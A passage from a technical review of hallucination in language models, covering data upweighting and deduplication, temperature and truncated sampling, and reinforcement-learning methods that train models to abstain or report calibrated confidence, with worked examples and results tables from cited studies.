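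The two-film example distinguishes between the explanations. A trigram model uses the previous two items, here the director and the genre, so it always gives the right year. It writes about each film half the time, and its miscalibration is zero. Repeating film A, by contrast, reduces the bigram model's errors only by skewing its output toward that film. Miao and Kearns likewise found that higher-order models, which use more of the preceding items, generally hallucinate less.

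Better memory can do this only for errors above the theoretical minimum. Below the minimum, putting more probability on remembered facts is the same as being miscalibrated. The example has no unseen facts, so all of the bigram model's errors come from its own limitations.

Miao and Kearns report that ordinary further training gradually improved accuracy but left hallucination high, while upweighting reduced hallucination and left accuracy unchanged. This gives some support to the view that upweighting shifts probability rather than teaching facts, since accuracy should have risen if the repeated examples had taught the model much. However, the test is not very sensitive, because only about 5 percent of examples were repeated. Even if accuracy on those had gone from 50 to 100 percent, overall accuracy would have risen by only 2.5 percentage points.

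A better experiment would compare models that recall the repeated facts equally well but assign different amounts of probability to unseen facts. The existing experiments show that upweighting reduces hallucination in these settings, and miscalibration remains a plausible but unproven explanation.

### What happens to variety

Miao and Kearns did not measure how varied their models' output was. A model can have a low hallucination rate because it gets many different facts right or because it keeps repeating a few. The two-film example suggests that variety matters, since correct statements about film B fall from 25 percent of the output to less than 1 percent when film A has ten copies.

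Variety also includes true statements that are not in the training data. Uzunoglu and colleagues extend the theory to science by adding a frontier, a set of unseen statements that existing knowledge makes plausible without settling whether they are true. If γ_f is the average chance that the model's frontier statements are true, weighted by how often it makes them, then:

expected discoveries ÷ expected frontier hallucinations = γ_f / (1 − γ_f)

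When half of these statements are true, the model makes one discovery for each hallucination, and when a tenth are true, it makes one for every nine hallucinations. If upweighting halved the probability of all frontier statements, it would halve both hallucinations and discoveries without changing their ratio.

Uzunoglu and colleagues also prove an upper limit on discovery that rises with the monofact rate. If the monofact rate is 20 percent and no frontier statement has more than a 50 percent chance of being true, a calibrated model can be expected to put at most about 10 percent of its probability on discoveries. In their experiments, models trained on data with more monofacts recovered more new materials and DNA modifications from test sets that were newer than the models' knowledge. The experiments did not use upweighting, so the claim that upweighting would reduce discovery is an inference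 from the theory.

Nobody loses much when a model stops guessing birthdays, but a model that stops guessing is less useful to a researcher who uses it to propose materials for testing.

### Duplicates in training data

Developers usually remove duplicate documents before training. Miao and Kearns argue that their results challenge the practice of always doing this, and in the 2025 version they suggest putting selected duplicates back during post-training.

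Removing duplicates has its own benefits for performance and privacy. *FictionalQA* notes that careful deduplication reduces memorisation and often improves overall performance, and that too much repetition can make a model worse. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence that models regenerate duplicated sequences much more often than others, which makes sensitive information easier to extract. The biographies in the upweighting experiments illustrate this risk, because the property that makes a model reliable about a person's details also makes it more likely to disclose them.

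Real training data contain errors, unlike the data the theorem assumes, and repeating a false statement in the data makes the model more confident in it. The case for selective upweighting therefore supports, at most, repeating a small, checked collection of public facts that a developer wants the model to state reliably. It does not justify keeping accidental duplicates from the web, which were not selected for truth or usefulness.

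Duplicates also distort the monofact rate. If a developer copies every document once, no fact appears exactly once, so the calculated rate drops to zero. The missing mass is unchanged because the copies contain no new facts. The Good-Turing estimate assumes independent draws, so anyone applying the bound has to count monofacts before adding copies. The upweighting experiments effectively do this by holding the rate fixed.

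### Temperature and truncated sampling

A developer can shift probability towards likely statements without retraining a model by changing the decoding method, the rule for choosing tokens from the model's probabilities. The bounds apply to the distribution of generated text, which depends on this rule, so the same trained model can be calibrated under one decoding method and miscalibrated under another.

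Temperature, τ, raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

p_i(τ) = p_i^(1/τ) / Σ p_j^(1/τ)

At temperature 1, the probabilities stay as they are. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the likely options, and at temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely one. Truncated sampling removes unlikely options. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely, while top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely options whose total probability reaches p.

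Suppose a model chooses among five statements, of which A, B and C are true and D and E are false. The distance in the table is the total variation distance from the original distribution, the measure that Mis is based on. The effective number of statements is one divided by the sum of the squared probabilities, so it would be 5 if all five were equally likely.

| Decoding | A | B | C | D | E | False | Distance | Effective number |
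|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1.5 | 32.9% | 24.0% | 17.1% | 14.7% | 11.2% | 26.0% | 0.08 | 4.4 |
| Temperature 1 | 40% | 25% | 15% | 12% | 8% | 20% | 0 | 3.8 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 60.2% | 23.5% | 8.5% | 5.4% | 2.4% | 7.8% | 0.20 | 2.3 |
| Top-p at 0.75 | 50% | 31.3% | 18.8% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 2.6 |
| Temperature 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 1 |

Lowering the temperature to 0.5 and using top-p truncation at 0.75 move the distribution equally far, but truncation removes all of the false statements, while the lower temperature leaves more than a third of them. Truncation also keeps more variety, because it does not favour A over B and C.

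Lower temperature works better when the false statements are numerous and individually rare. If the same 20 percent were spread evenly over 1,000 false statements, temperature 0.5 would reduce it to about 0.02 percent. This calculation applies the temperature to whole statements, but real decoders apply it to one token at a time. The effect on a complete statement therefore depends on where in the sentence the model is uncertain, and truncation can remove a rare but correct name.

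All of this works only if the false statements are in the tail. If A were the false one, temperature 0.5 would raise the fabrication rate from 40 to 60 percent, and temperature 0 would raise it to 100 percent. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026), a paper on hallucination in industrial uses, does not treat temperature as a remedy because lowering it makes answers more repeatable but cannot correct missing, outdated or wrong associations stored in the model.

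The benefit is more limited when the five options are answers to a single question, each with the stated chance of being right. Sampling at temperature 1 then gives a wrong answer 73 percent of the time. Always choosing A lowers that to 60 percent, and no decoding rule that has to pick one of the five can do better. For an unknown birthday with 365 equally likely dates, temperature doesn't change the error rate.

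### Experiments on temperature

High temperature does the clearest harm on questions that a model can answer. *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025) tested each model on questions it had already answered correctly, asking each question ten times at each of several temperatures. Accuracy fell as temperature rose for every model and dataset. Some small Llama models lost more than 60 percent of their accuracy, while GPT-4o-mini and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model lost less. The selection of questions exaggerates the effect, because a model that starts with only correct answers can't gain any. Accuracy might have risen on questions where the model's most likely answer was wrong.

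Raising the temperature also makes longer text less factual in some tests. *Can Hallucinations Help?* (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B describe molecules at temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9, and factual consistency decreased as the temperature rose. The researchers then gave the descriptions to a model to help with drug-discovery tasks. The model's accuracy varied by less than 3 percentage points across temperatures and did not fall steadily, so the extra errors had little effect on these tasks.

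Other experiments found that temperature had almost no effect. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared temperatures 0 and 1 on 1,094 questions about little-known subjects, with four recent open models and all other settings fixed. The share of questions with complete recall changed by at most 0.46 percentage points, and no change was statistically significant. *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) tested answers based on a supplied text at four temperatures between 0 and 1. Most models' scores varied by no more than 0.01 to 0.02. The exception was Falcon-7B, whose score for similarity to the reference answers fell from 0.60 to 0.47 on one dataset.

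One small test found the opposite trend, with fewer hallucinations at a higher temperature. *Grounded Optimization* (2026) used GPT-4.1-nano to rewrite personal documents and detected an average of 2.48 hallucinations at temperature 0 and 1.80 at temperature 1. The standard deviations were larger than the averages, and the paper treats the trend with caution.

The largest of these experiments, in Roig's *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), tested 35 open models on questions about supplied documents at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1. Some questions asked about people or things that did not appear in the documents, or about details that the documents left out, so any specific answer was a fabrication. Across 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware, temperature 0 gave the best overall accuracy in 60 percent, but a higher temperature gave the lowest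 fabrication rate in 53 percent.

Roig concludes that setting the temperature to zero can increase hallucination for most models. But the comparison is uneven because it sets temperature 0 against the best of three higher settings, and one of those three would come out best about 75 percent of the time even if temperature had no effect. Temperature 0 had the lowest fabrication rate in 47 percent of cases, nearly twice the 25 percent expected by chance, so the results favour low temperature more than Roig's conclusion suggests. The differences are small. At the shortest document length, the median gap in overall accuracy between a model's best and worst temperature was about 2 percentage points, compared with more than 70 points between the best and worst models.

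These weak effects are what we would expect from the five-item example if modern models usually put most of their probability on one answer, because changing the temperature would then shift little probability. Changing the temperature also cannot make a model refuse when its most likely response is an invented answer, which is the failure that Roig's questions about nonexistent things detect.

Low temperature has drawbacks too. Roig found that models fell into endless repetition up to 48 times as often at temperature 0 as at temperature 1. Answers also vary less. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), which studies how to detect hallucinations, sampled several answers to each question and grouped them by meaning. At higher temperatures, fewer questions got answers that all meant the same thing. The extra variety did not consistently help to identify hallucinations, because some of it was unrelated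 to whether the answer was right.

A detector that compares repeated answers works only if the answers vary when the model is guessing. At temperature 1, a model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates will give different dates on almost every pair of attempts, which shows that it is guessing. At temperature 0, it gives the same date both times, so a rule that abstains only when two answers disagree would accept the guess.

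## Experiments that train models to abstain

Unlike lowering the temperature, training can make a model decline a question that it would otherwise make up an answer to, because training can raise the probability of "I don't know" (IDK) itself. R-Tuning, an early method published by Hanning Zhang and colleagues in 2024, trains a model to imitate examples. It estimates which questions the model can answer, writes examples that answer those questions and express uncertainty about the rest, and fine-tunes the model on them.

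More recent work mostly uses reinforcement learning. The model attempts each training question several times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The standard reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so IDK gets the same reward as an error. Researchers have tried to correct this with a fixed penalty for errors, with a reward for accurate confidence, and with penalties that depend on a confidence target in the prompt.

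Training a model to abstain can reduce its overall error rate just by making it answer fewer questions. The number of correct answers shows whether the model has also become better at choosing which questions to answer.

### A fixed penalty for errors

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tested leading models on mathematics, medicine and science questions and found that they almost never abstained, even when the prompt warned of severe penalties for errors. Their remedy, reinforced hesitation, puts the penalty into the training reward:

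R = 1 for a right answer, 0 for IDK, −λ for a wrong answer

As on a test that deducts marks for wrong answers, the penalty λ sets the confidence above which answering has a higher expected score than abstaining. This threshold is 50 percent for λ = 1 and 90 percent for λ = 9.

Suppose a model attempts a question eight times. It answers correctly twice, answers incorrectly four times and says "I don't know" twice. Training makes a response more likely if its reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below.

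| Response | Standard reward | Difference from average | Reward with λ = 1 | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | +0.75 | 1 | +1.25 |
| IDK | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | +0.25 |
| Wrong | 0 | −0.25 | −1 | −0.75 |

The standard reward discourages IDK as much as it discourages errors. With the penalty, training encourages IDK on this question because the model's answers to it are usually wrong. If six attempts were right, one was wrong and one was IDK, the average reward would be 0.625, and training with the same penalty would discourage IDK.

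Because λ is fixed during training, each level of caution needs its own model. Mohamadi and colleagues combine these models into cascades, in which a question that one model declines goes to another trained for a different level of caution. They also try asking the same model again after it abstains, which can recover right answers but also gives the model more chances to guess. A model that abstains 80 percent of the time on a question it cannot answer has a 67 percent chance of giving an answer at least once in five tries.

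In *CalibraRL*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report results for TruthRL, a 2025 method that uses the same reward with λ = 1. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on a set of factual questions called Natural Questions and supplied five Wikipedia passages with each one. Except in the last column, the table converts their results into shares of all questions.

| Method | Coverage | Right answers | Overall error rate | Selective error rate |
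|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to abstain when unsure, no training | 64.0% | 27.5% | 36.6% | 57.1% |
| R-Tuning | 36.3% | 22.3% | 14.0% | 38.6% |
| Standard reward | 99.9% | 49.5% | 50.5% | 50.5% |
| TruthRL (λ = 1) | 53.1% | 33.7% | 19.4% | 36.5% |

TruthRL's overall error rate is 31 percentage points lower than that of the model trained with the standard reward. Most of the difference comes from abstaining more often. If the standard model had abstained at random until it answered only 53.1 percent of questions, its overall error rate would have been 26.8 percent. The remaining 7 points come from TruthRL's better selection of which questions to answer.

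A model trained with TruthRL gives more right answers than the untrained model and makes about half as many errors. A model trained with R-Tuning makes fewer errors still, but it gives fewer right answers than the untrained model.

### A reward for accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to state a confidence with every answer. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), subtracts a penalty for inaccurate confidence from the usual reward. If c is the stated confidence, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is:

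R = y − (c − y)²

The squared term is the Brier score. A right answer given with 90 percent confidence scores 0.99. A wrong answer loses 0.81 at 90 percent confidence but only 0.01 at 10 percent.

To see why this rewards honesty, let p be the true chance that the answer is right. The expected reward is:

p − p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c² = p² − (c − p)²

Only the last term depends on the stated confidence c, and that term is zero when c = p. An answer with a 60 percent chance of being right earns 0.36 on average if the model reports 60 percent, 0.27 if it reports 90 percent, and 0.20 if it reports 100 percent.

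The same formula shows that the model has no reason to give a worse answer to make its confidence more accurate. A model that reports its true probability p of being right earns p² on average, so an answer with a 60 percent chance of being right earns 0.36, while one with a 30 percent chance earns 0.09. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns nothing.

Some scores that reward honest confidence lack this second property. With the logarithmic score in place of the Brier score, the honest 60 percent answer would earn 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average. The deliberately wrong answer would still earn zero, so training would favour the wrong answer. Damani and colleagues prove that their result extends to bounded scores that reward honest confidence, but this doesn't cover the logarithmic score, which is unbounded.

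The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open base model, on 20,000 examples from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. To create uncertainty, they removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the examples. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and six other sets of questions. AUROC in the table is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 means confidence doesn't help tell them apart.

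| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy on other sets | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Standard reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Standard reward, plus a second model that estimates confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

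On HotpotQA, RLCR improved confidence calibration, reducing the ECE from 0.37 to 0.03, but it did not lower the overall error rate. The error rate was 37.9 percent, compared with 37.0 percent under the standard reward. All of these models answer every question, so the overall error rate is 100 percent minus accuracy. To reduce errors, a developer still has to withhold low-confidence answers.

An AUROC of 0.69 limits how well that can work, because a wrong answer gets a higher confidence than a right one nearly a third of the time. The average probability that the standard model gave to the words of its answer is a simpler signal, and it did slightly better on HotpotQA, with an AUROC of 0.72 despite an ECE of 0.36. Its AUROC on the other question sets was only 0.60.

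On mathematics problems, where training used a different dataset, RLCR reduced the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10. A version first trained to imitate written analyses of uncertainty was even better calibrated, but its accuracy on other subjects fell significantly. Damani and colleagues suspect that the imitation stage caused the model to lose some of its earlier abilities.

### Confidence targets in the prompt

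When a model states its confidence, a user can apply any threshold, but needs a separate rule to hide the answers that fall below it. A behaviorally calibrated model would itself abstain when its confidence was below a target stated in the prompt. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to train such a model in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. For each training example, they drew a target t at random, stated it in the prompt, and set the penalty for an error to t/(1 − t).

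The attempt failed because the model's rates of abstention and error hardly changed with the target, and it abstained too often even when the target was zero. Wu and colleagues blamed the noise from training on many targets at once. Mohamadi and colleagues had argued that a single model lacks the capacity to serve every level of risk.

He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trace the failure to a step in the training algorithm. The algorithm, GRPO, subtracts the group's average from each reward and then divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four of eight attempts are wrong and four are IDK:

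| | Target 50% | Target 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for a wrong answer | −1 | −9 |
| Reward for IDK | 0 | 0 |
| Group average | −0.5 | −4.5 |
| Wrong and IDK after subtracting the average | −0.5 and +0.5 | −4.5 and +4.5 |
| After dividing by the standard deviation | −1 and +1 | −1 and +1 |

The division removes the difference between the targets in any group with only two kinds of outcome. Groups with all three kinds keep some of the difference, but they were rare and became rarer during training. Groups in which every attempt earned the same reward provide no signal.

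He and colleagues therefore leave out the division. Without it, examples with high targets can dominate training, because the penalty for an error is 9 at a target of 90 percent and 99 at 99 percent. To counter this, they multiply all the rewards for a target t by (1 − t)^b. This doesn't change when answering is better than abstaining, because it scales the rewards for right answers, errors and abstentions equally. At a target of 90 percent and b = 1, the reward is 0.1 for a right answer and −0.9 for an error. They raise b steadily from 0 to 1, so that the differences between targets are strong early in training and the updates are stable later. They call the method RLEC.

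Two further tests support their explanation. When they put the division back, the model again behaved almost identically at every target. Doubling the number of attempts per question in the earlier method did not fix this problem.

They trained two Qwen3 base models, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, on 15,000 mathematics problems and 15,000 HotpotQA examples. As the target rose from 10 to 90 percent, the smaller model's coverage fell from about 81 to 51 percent, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68 to 81 percent. Wrong answers therefore fell from roughly 26 to 10 percent of all questions, and right answers fell from about 55 to 41 percent. Random abstention to the same coverage would have left wrong answers on about 16 percent of questions, so here too the reduction came partly from answering fewer questions and partly from abstaining more often on those the model would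 have got wrong.

RLEC models don't state a confidence, so they have no ECE. He et al. instead measure the average shortfall, or how far the accuracy of the answers falls below the target. They also compute a score in which, at target t, a right answer scores 1 − t, a wrong answer scores −t, and IDK scores zero. The table shows the 30-billion-parameter model's results on all eight of their benchmarks and on SimpleQA-Verified, a cleaned set of obscure factual questions. For RLCR, a rule outside the model withheld answers whose stated confidence was below the target.

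| Training | Accuracy when answering everything | Average shortfall | Score | Accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified | Average shortfall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward | 64.0% | 4.5 points | 0.195 | 9.4% | 37.2 points | −0.309 |
| RLCR with outside rule | 64.2% | 2.5 points | 0.236 | 8.9% | 36.7 points | −0.311 |
| RLEC | 64.1% | 0.1 points | 0.261 | 8.3% | 36.8 points | −0.132 |

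Across all benchmarks combined, RLEC met the targets almost exactly and lost no accuracy. But on SimpleQA-Verified, its answers missed the target by an average of 37 percentage points, and a model that always answered IDK would have scored higher. This seriously limits its use for reducing hallucination, because the benchmark's obscure names and dates are the kind of arbitrary facts that the calibration bounds concern.

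RLEC is also not clearly better than RLCR at choosing which questions to answer. The two larger models had similar risk-coverage curves, and the smaller RLCR model scored higher (0.235) than the smaller RLEC model (0.214). RLEC's advantage is mainly finer control. Its behaviour changed smoothly when the target moved in steps of one percentage point, while RLCR's stated confidences were all multiples of 10 percent. He and colleagues trained each model only once, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

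### Averaging over the targets

After their first method failed, Wu and colleagues removed the targets from the prompt and asked the model to state its confidence. They calculated the reward this confidence would earn at each possible target and averaged the rewards. If every target is equally likely, this average is the RLCR reward, so training for all targets at once is mathematically the same as training for accurate confidence.

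Qwen3-4B-Instruct was trained on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems, and on the factual questions of SimpleQA. The calibration error in the table is a smoothed version of expected calibration error (ECE).

| Model | BeyondAIME accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | SimpleQA accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
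| Qwen3-4B before this training | 29.1% | 0.63 | 0.72 | 6.2% | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-4B, confidence reward | 39.5% | 0.18 | 0.90 | 5.8% | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5, no extra training | 68.0% | 0.16 | 0.71 | 43.8% | 0.10 | 0.84 |

With the standard reward, the same model reached 36.1 percent on BeyondAIME with a calibration error of 0.56, so better calibration did not lower accuracy. The small model also distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones better than GPT-5 did on these problems.

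Wu and colleagues conclude from the SimpleQA results that calibration is a skill independent of factual knowledge, but the error rates support a weaker claim. Wu and colleagues report how often the model would either give a right answer or withhold a wrong one if it abstained below 50 percent confidence. On BeyondAIME it would do so 78 percent of the time, so it would answer at most 22 percent of all questions wrongly, compared with 60.5 percent if it answered every question. At most 36 percent of the answers it gave would be wrong.

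On SimpleQA, the model correctly decided whether to answer only 54 percent of the time, so its overall error rate was between 40 and 46 percent. The same calculation gives 80 to 86 percent before training, which means training removed about half of the errors. But at least 89 percent of the answers it still gave were wrong, compared with 94 percent if it had answered everything, so nearly all of the improvement came from abstaining. A calibration error of 0.46 at an accuracy of 6 percent also suggests that the model's stated confidence averaged about 50 percent.

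Ordinary reinforcement learning can produce an accurate confidence estimate as a by-product. Some algorithms train a second network, the critic, to predict the reward a response will earn. With the standard reward, this prediction estimates the chance that the answer is right. On BeyondAIME, the critic had a calibration error of 0.06, while the model trained alongside it overstated its confidence when asked. On SimpleQA, however, the critic's error was 0.67, worse than the confidence-trained model's.

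Wu and colleagues also trained models to attach a confidence to each step of a solution, so that a reader could see which steps were doubtful. The grader checked only the final answer, so the training depended on how the step confidences were combined. If they are multiplied, ten steps at 80 percent each give an overall confidence of 11 percent, so a wrong solution can look well calibrated while every step is overconfident. Using the lowest confidence instead encourages the model to identify the weakest step. Training with the lowest confidence raised the AUROC for individual steps from 0.62 to 0.79, compared with 0.74 for multiplication.

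### Answers from retrieved documents

Many assistants search for documents and answer from what they find, but the documents may not contain the answer, or the model may misread them. CalibraRL, the method that Zhang and colleagues developed for this setting, adjusts the fixed penalty in two ways. For an answer, the reward is:

R = 2y − 1 − 0.5(c − y)²

Here c is the average probability that the model gives to the words of its answer. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1.41 if c is 0.9 and 1.05 if c is 0.3.

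The reward for IDK depends on the model's other attempts at the same question. From these, the method estimates the probability Q that the model's answers to the question are right less than half the time:

R = 0.5(2Q − 1)

If one of six answers is right, Q is 0.94 and the reward for IDK is 0.44. If five are right, Q is 0.06 and the reward is −0.44. With a fixed reward of zero, both abstentions would score the same.

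CalibraRL made fewer errors than TruthRL in all six combinations of model and dataset. Two of them show that such a reduction can come about in different ways:

| Model and questions | Method | Coverage | Right answers | Overall error rate | Selective error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, Natural Questions | TruthRL | 53.1% | 33.7% | 19.4% | 36.5% |
| | CalibraRL | 38.6% | 26.5% | 12.1% | 31.4% |
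| Qwen2.5 7B, TriviaQA | TruthRL | 78.9% | 59.6% | 19.3% | 24.4% |
| | CalibraRL | 78.6% | 63.2% | 15.4% | 19.6% |

On Natural Questions, CalibraRL gave 7.3 fewer wrong answers and 7.2 fewer right answers per 100 questions. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse an error is than no answer. On TriviaQA, coverage stayed almost the same, errors fell and right answers increased, so the method was better whatever the penalty for an error.

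CalibraRL also reduced the ECE from 0.32 to 0.19 for Llama on Natural Questions and from 0.24 to 0.17 for Qwen on TriviaQA. The average reduction across all six combinations was 31 percent. Confidence calibration therefore improved as hallucination fell, although the figures before and after training cover different questions because Zhang and colleagues calculate ECE only on the questions a model answers. The theorem's miscalibration term would normally increase when training replaces guesses with IDK, but none of these experiments measured it.

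The two adjustments contributed little. Removing either one reduced the average accuracy of the answers by at most 1.6 percentage points, and each result comes from a single training run. Starting from a model already trained with R-Tuning made the results worse. For Llama, it lowered the average accuracy of the answers from 68.7 percent to 60.1 percent.

### Training the model or training a selector

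A developer can train a separate selector to decide which of a model's answers to show, instead of retraining the model itself. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on Qwen3-14B, without retrieved documents.

Their selector is a copy of the model with a small set of added trained weights. It takes a question and a proposed answer and estimates the probability that the answer is right. They trained it on 8,000 of the original model's answers to TriviaQA questions, then used 500 more questions to calibrate its estimates. They also tested a filter that takes less compute, in which they ask the original model whether its own answer is true and calibrate that estimate in the same way. Both methods show an answer only if the estimated probability is above the requested threshold.

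For reinforcement learning, they trained four variants three times each, on 504 questions per run. Three variants used the RLEC reward with b = 1, and the fourth used a fixed penalty. The table shows results on 2,000 new TriviaQA questions, averaged over thresholds of 65 and 85 percent.

| Method | Coverage | Right answers | Overall error rate | Selective error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in the prompt, no training | 79.4% | 45.3% | 34.1% | 42.9% |
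| Best reinforcement learning variant | 27.6% | 21.5% | 6.1% | 22.1% |
| Calibrated filter | 20.2% | 15.6% | 4.6% | 23.0% |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 26.4% | 4.5% | 14.5% |

The filter and the selector had nearly the same overall error rate, but the selector showed 11 more correct answers per 100 questions because it was better at choosing which answers to show, not because it abstained more. Terven and colleagues do not report ECE, but the selector's AUROC was 0.85, against the filter's 0.78, and its Brier score was lower.

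The results for reinforcement learning were inconclusive because they varied too much between runs. Raising the threshold from 65 to 85 percent reduced coverage by only 2.0 percentage points in the best variant, and by 2.2 points in the variant whose penalty ignored the threshold. The experiments by He and colleagues suggest one possible reason, since their models also did not distinguish between targets when b was 1 throughout. If the model answers on every attempt at a question, changing the threshold shifts every reward by the same amount, and subtracting the average removes the shift. The runs were also far smaller than those for RLEC, and the selector was trained on about four times as many questions. The comparison therefore favours the selector at this budget but does not show that reinforcement learning is weaker in general.

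The selector did less well on Natural Questions, which it had not been trained on. It showed answers to 9.5 percent of the questions, and 43 percent of those answers were wrong. The filter did worse, with 64 percent wrong. Abstaining on every question would have scored higher than either method.

Automatic grading probably inflates all of these error rates, because it accepts only answers that match a listed reference. In a check of 150 responses, a reviewer working with ChatGPT found that 40 answers marked wrong were right. Correcting these grades hardly changed the selector's advantage on TriviaQA.

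A selector also separates the two kinds of calibration in practice. It does not change the model that produces the answers, so that model keeps whatever generative calibration it had. Only the combined system, which replaces some answers with IDK, departs from the training distribution.

### What trained confidence tracks

In these experiments, models judged their answers much better on questions like those in their training data than on other questions. One explanation is that training teaches a shortcut that resembles self-knowledge only under familiar conditions. Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, tested this explanation on 10 open models, using multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic.

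The researchers trained each model to predict, before answering, how likely it was to choose the correct option. They kept some topics out of the training data for testing. Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation on the withheld topics was 0.73. Part of the increase may come from a change in how the researchers measured confidence, because they asked the untrained models for a number but read the trained models' confidence from internal activations.

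They then compared the trained confidence with output consistency, which measures how strongly a model concentrates its probability on one option. For M options with probabilities p₁ to p_M:

consistency = 1 + Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ) / ln(M)

Consistency is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if the model always picks the same one. The score doesn't depend on which option is correct. A model that gives 97 percent to a wrong option and 1 percent to each of the other three has a consistency of 0.88 but is right only 1 percent of the time.

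For Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions, trained confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The model was far too confident on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option. In arithmetic, where the withheld topics were much closer to the training topics, trained confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. The other models' trained confidence also generally correlated better with accuracy near the training data and with consistency further from it.

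Consistency is still a useful signal for the errors that the calibration bounds predict. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 possible birthdays has very low consistency, so it will abstain if it has learned to do so when consistency is low. It will answer if it strongly favours one wrong date, which can happen when the training text contains an error or the model confuses two people.

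This could explain why RLCR's ECE was 0.03 on HotpotQA but 0.21 on other questions. A change in difficulty could also contribute. A model that learned its confidence on problems it often solves will tend to be overconfident on SimpleQA, where it is right 6 percent of the time, even if it generally gives right answers more confidence than wrong ones. Recalibrating on the new questions would correct for the change in difficulty but not for reliably repeated errors, because the model would still give those errors about as much confidence as right answers.

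The experiment covers fairly small models that answered without written reasoning, and the trained versions could only estimate confidence, not answer questions. The models learned to track consistency early in training, but learned to track accuracy later and only on topics close to the training topics. Within these limits, the results suggest that developers should train abstention on questions close to the ones users will ask, and for long enough that the model learns to track accuracy.

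## Measurements of calibration before and after post-training

Developers use most post-training to make a model follow instructions, please human raters and solve problems, rather than to teach abstention. Any change in calibration is a side effect, and OpenAI published the best-known measurement of it in 2023.

### The GPT-4 charts

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) charts the model's calibration before and after post-training on part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. OpenAI took the probability that GPT-4 gave to each of the options A to D, grouped options with similar probabilities, and plotted how often the options in each group were right. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.007 for the pretrained model and 0.074 after post-training, which included reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

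Both papers on the bounds reprint the charts. Kalai and Vempala use them to illustrate the trade-off their theorem suggests, in which post-training reduces hallucination but makes models less calibrated. Kalai and colleagues use them as evidence that base models are often calibrated and may lose calibration when training moves from log-loss to reinforcement learning.

The charts do not show whether a model can trade calibration for fewer errors. Every question has one right option and no IDK option, so a model cannot avoid errors by becoming miscalibrated. GPT-4's average score on multiple-choice exams hardly changed, from 73.7 percent before RLHF to 74.0 percent after. OpenAI found large gains in truthfulness, but on other tests, such as TruthfulQA, which offers common misconceptions as wrong answers.

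The ECE of 0.074 is also hard to compare with later figures, because the charts count all four options and most studies count only the one to which the model assigns the highest probability. Suppose a model assigns 90 percent probability to its top option and divides the rest evenly among the other three, and the top option is right 60 percent of the time. The gap is 30 percentage points for the top option and 10 points for each of the others, so the average over all four is only 15 points.

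### Calibration over meanings

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measured calibration on open questions, where the same answer can be worded in many ways. They sampled 50 answers to each question at temperature 1 and grouped those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. They took the largest group as the model's prediction and its share of the samples as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, the confidence is 70 percent.

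More than 650 experiments covered base and post-trained models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia, hard factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a phrase or a sentence, and the small ones were no worse than the large ones. Post-trained models were often miscalibrated, usually by being overconfident.

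Written reasoning also worsened calibration on the mathematics problems, even in base models, which became underconfident. On school-level problems, the base models' most frequent answer was almost always right, but many of the 50 attempts gave a different answer. Comparing a base model that answers directly with an assistant that reasons first therefore mixes the effects of training and reasoning.

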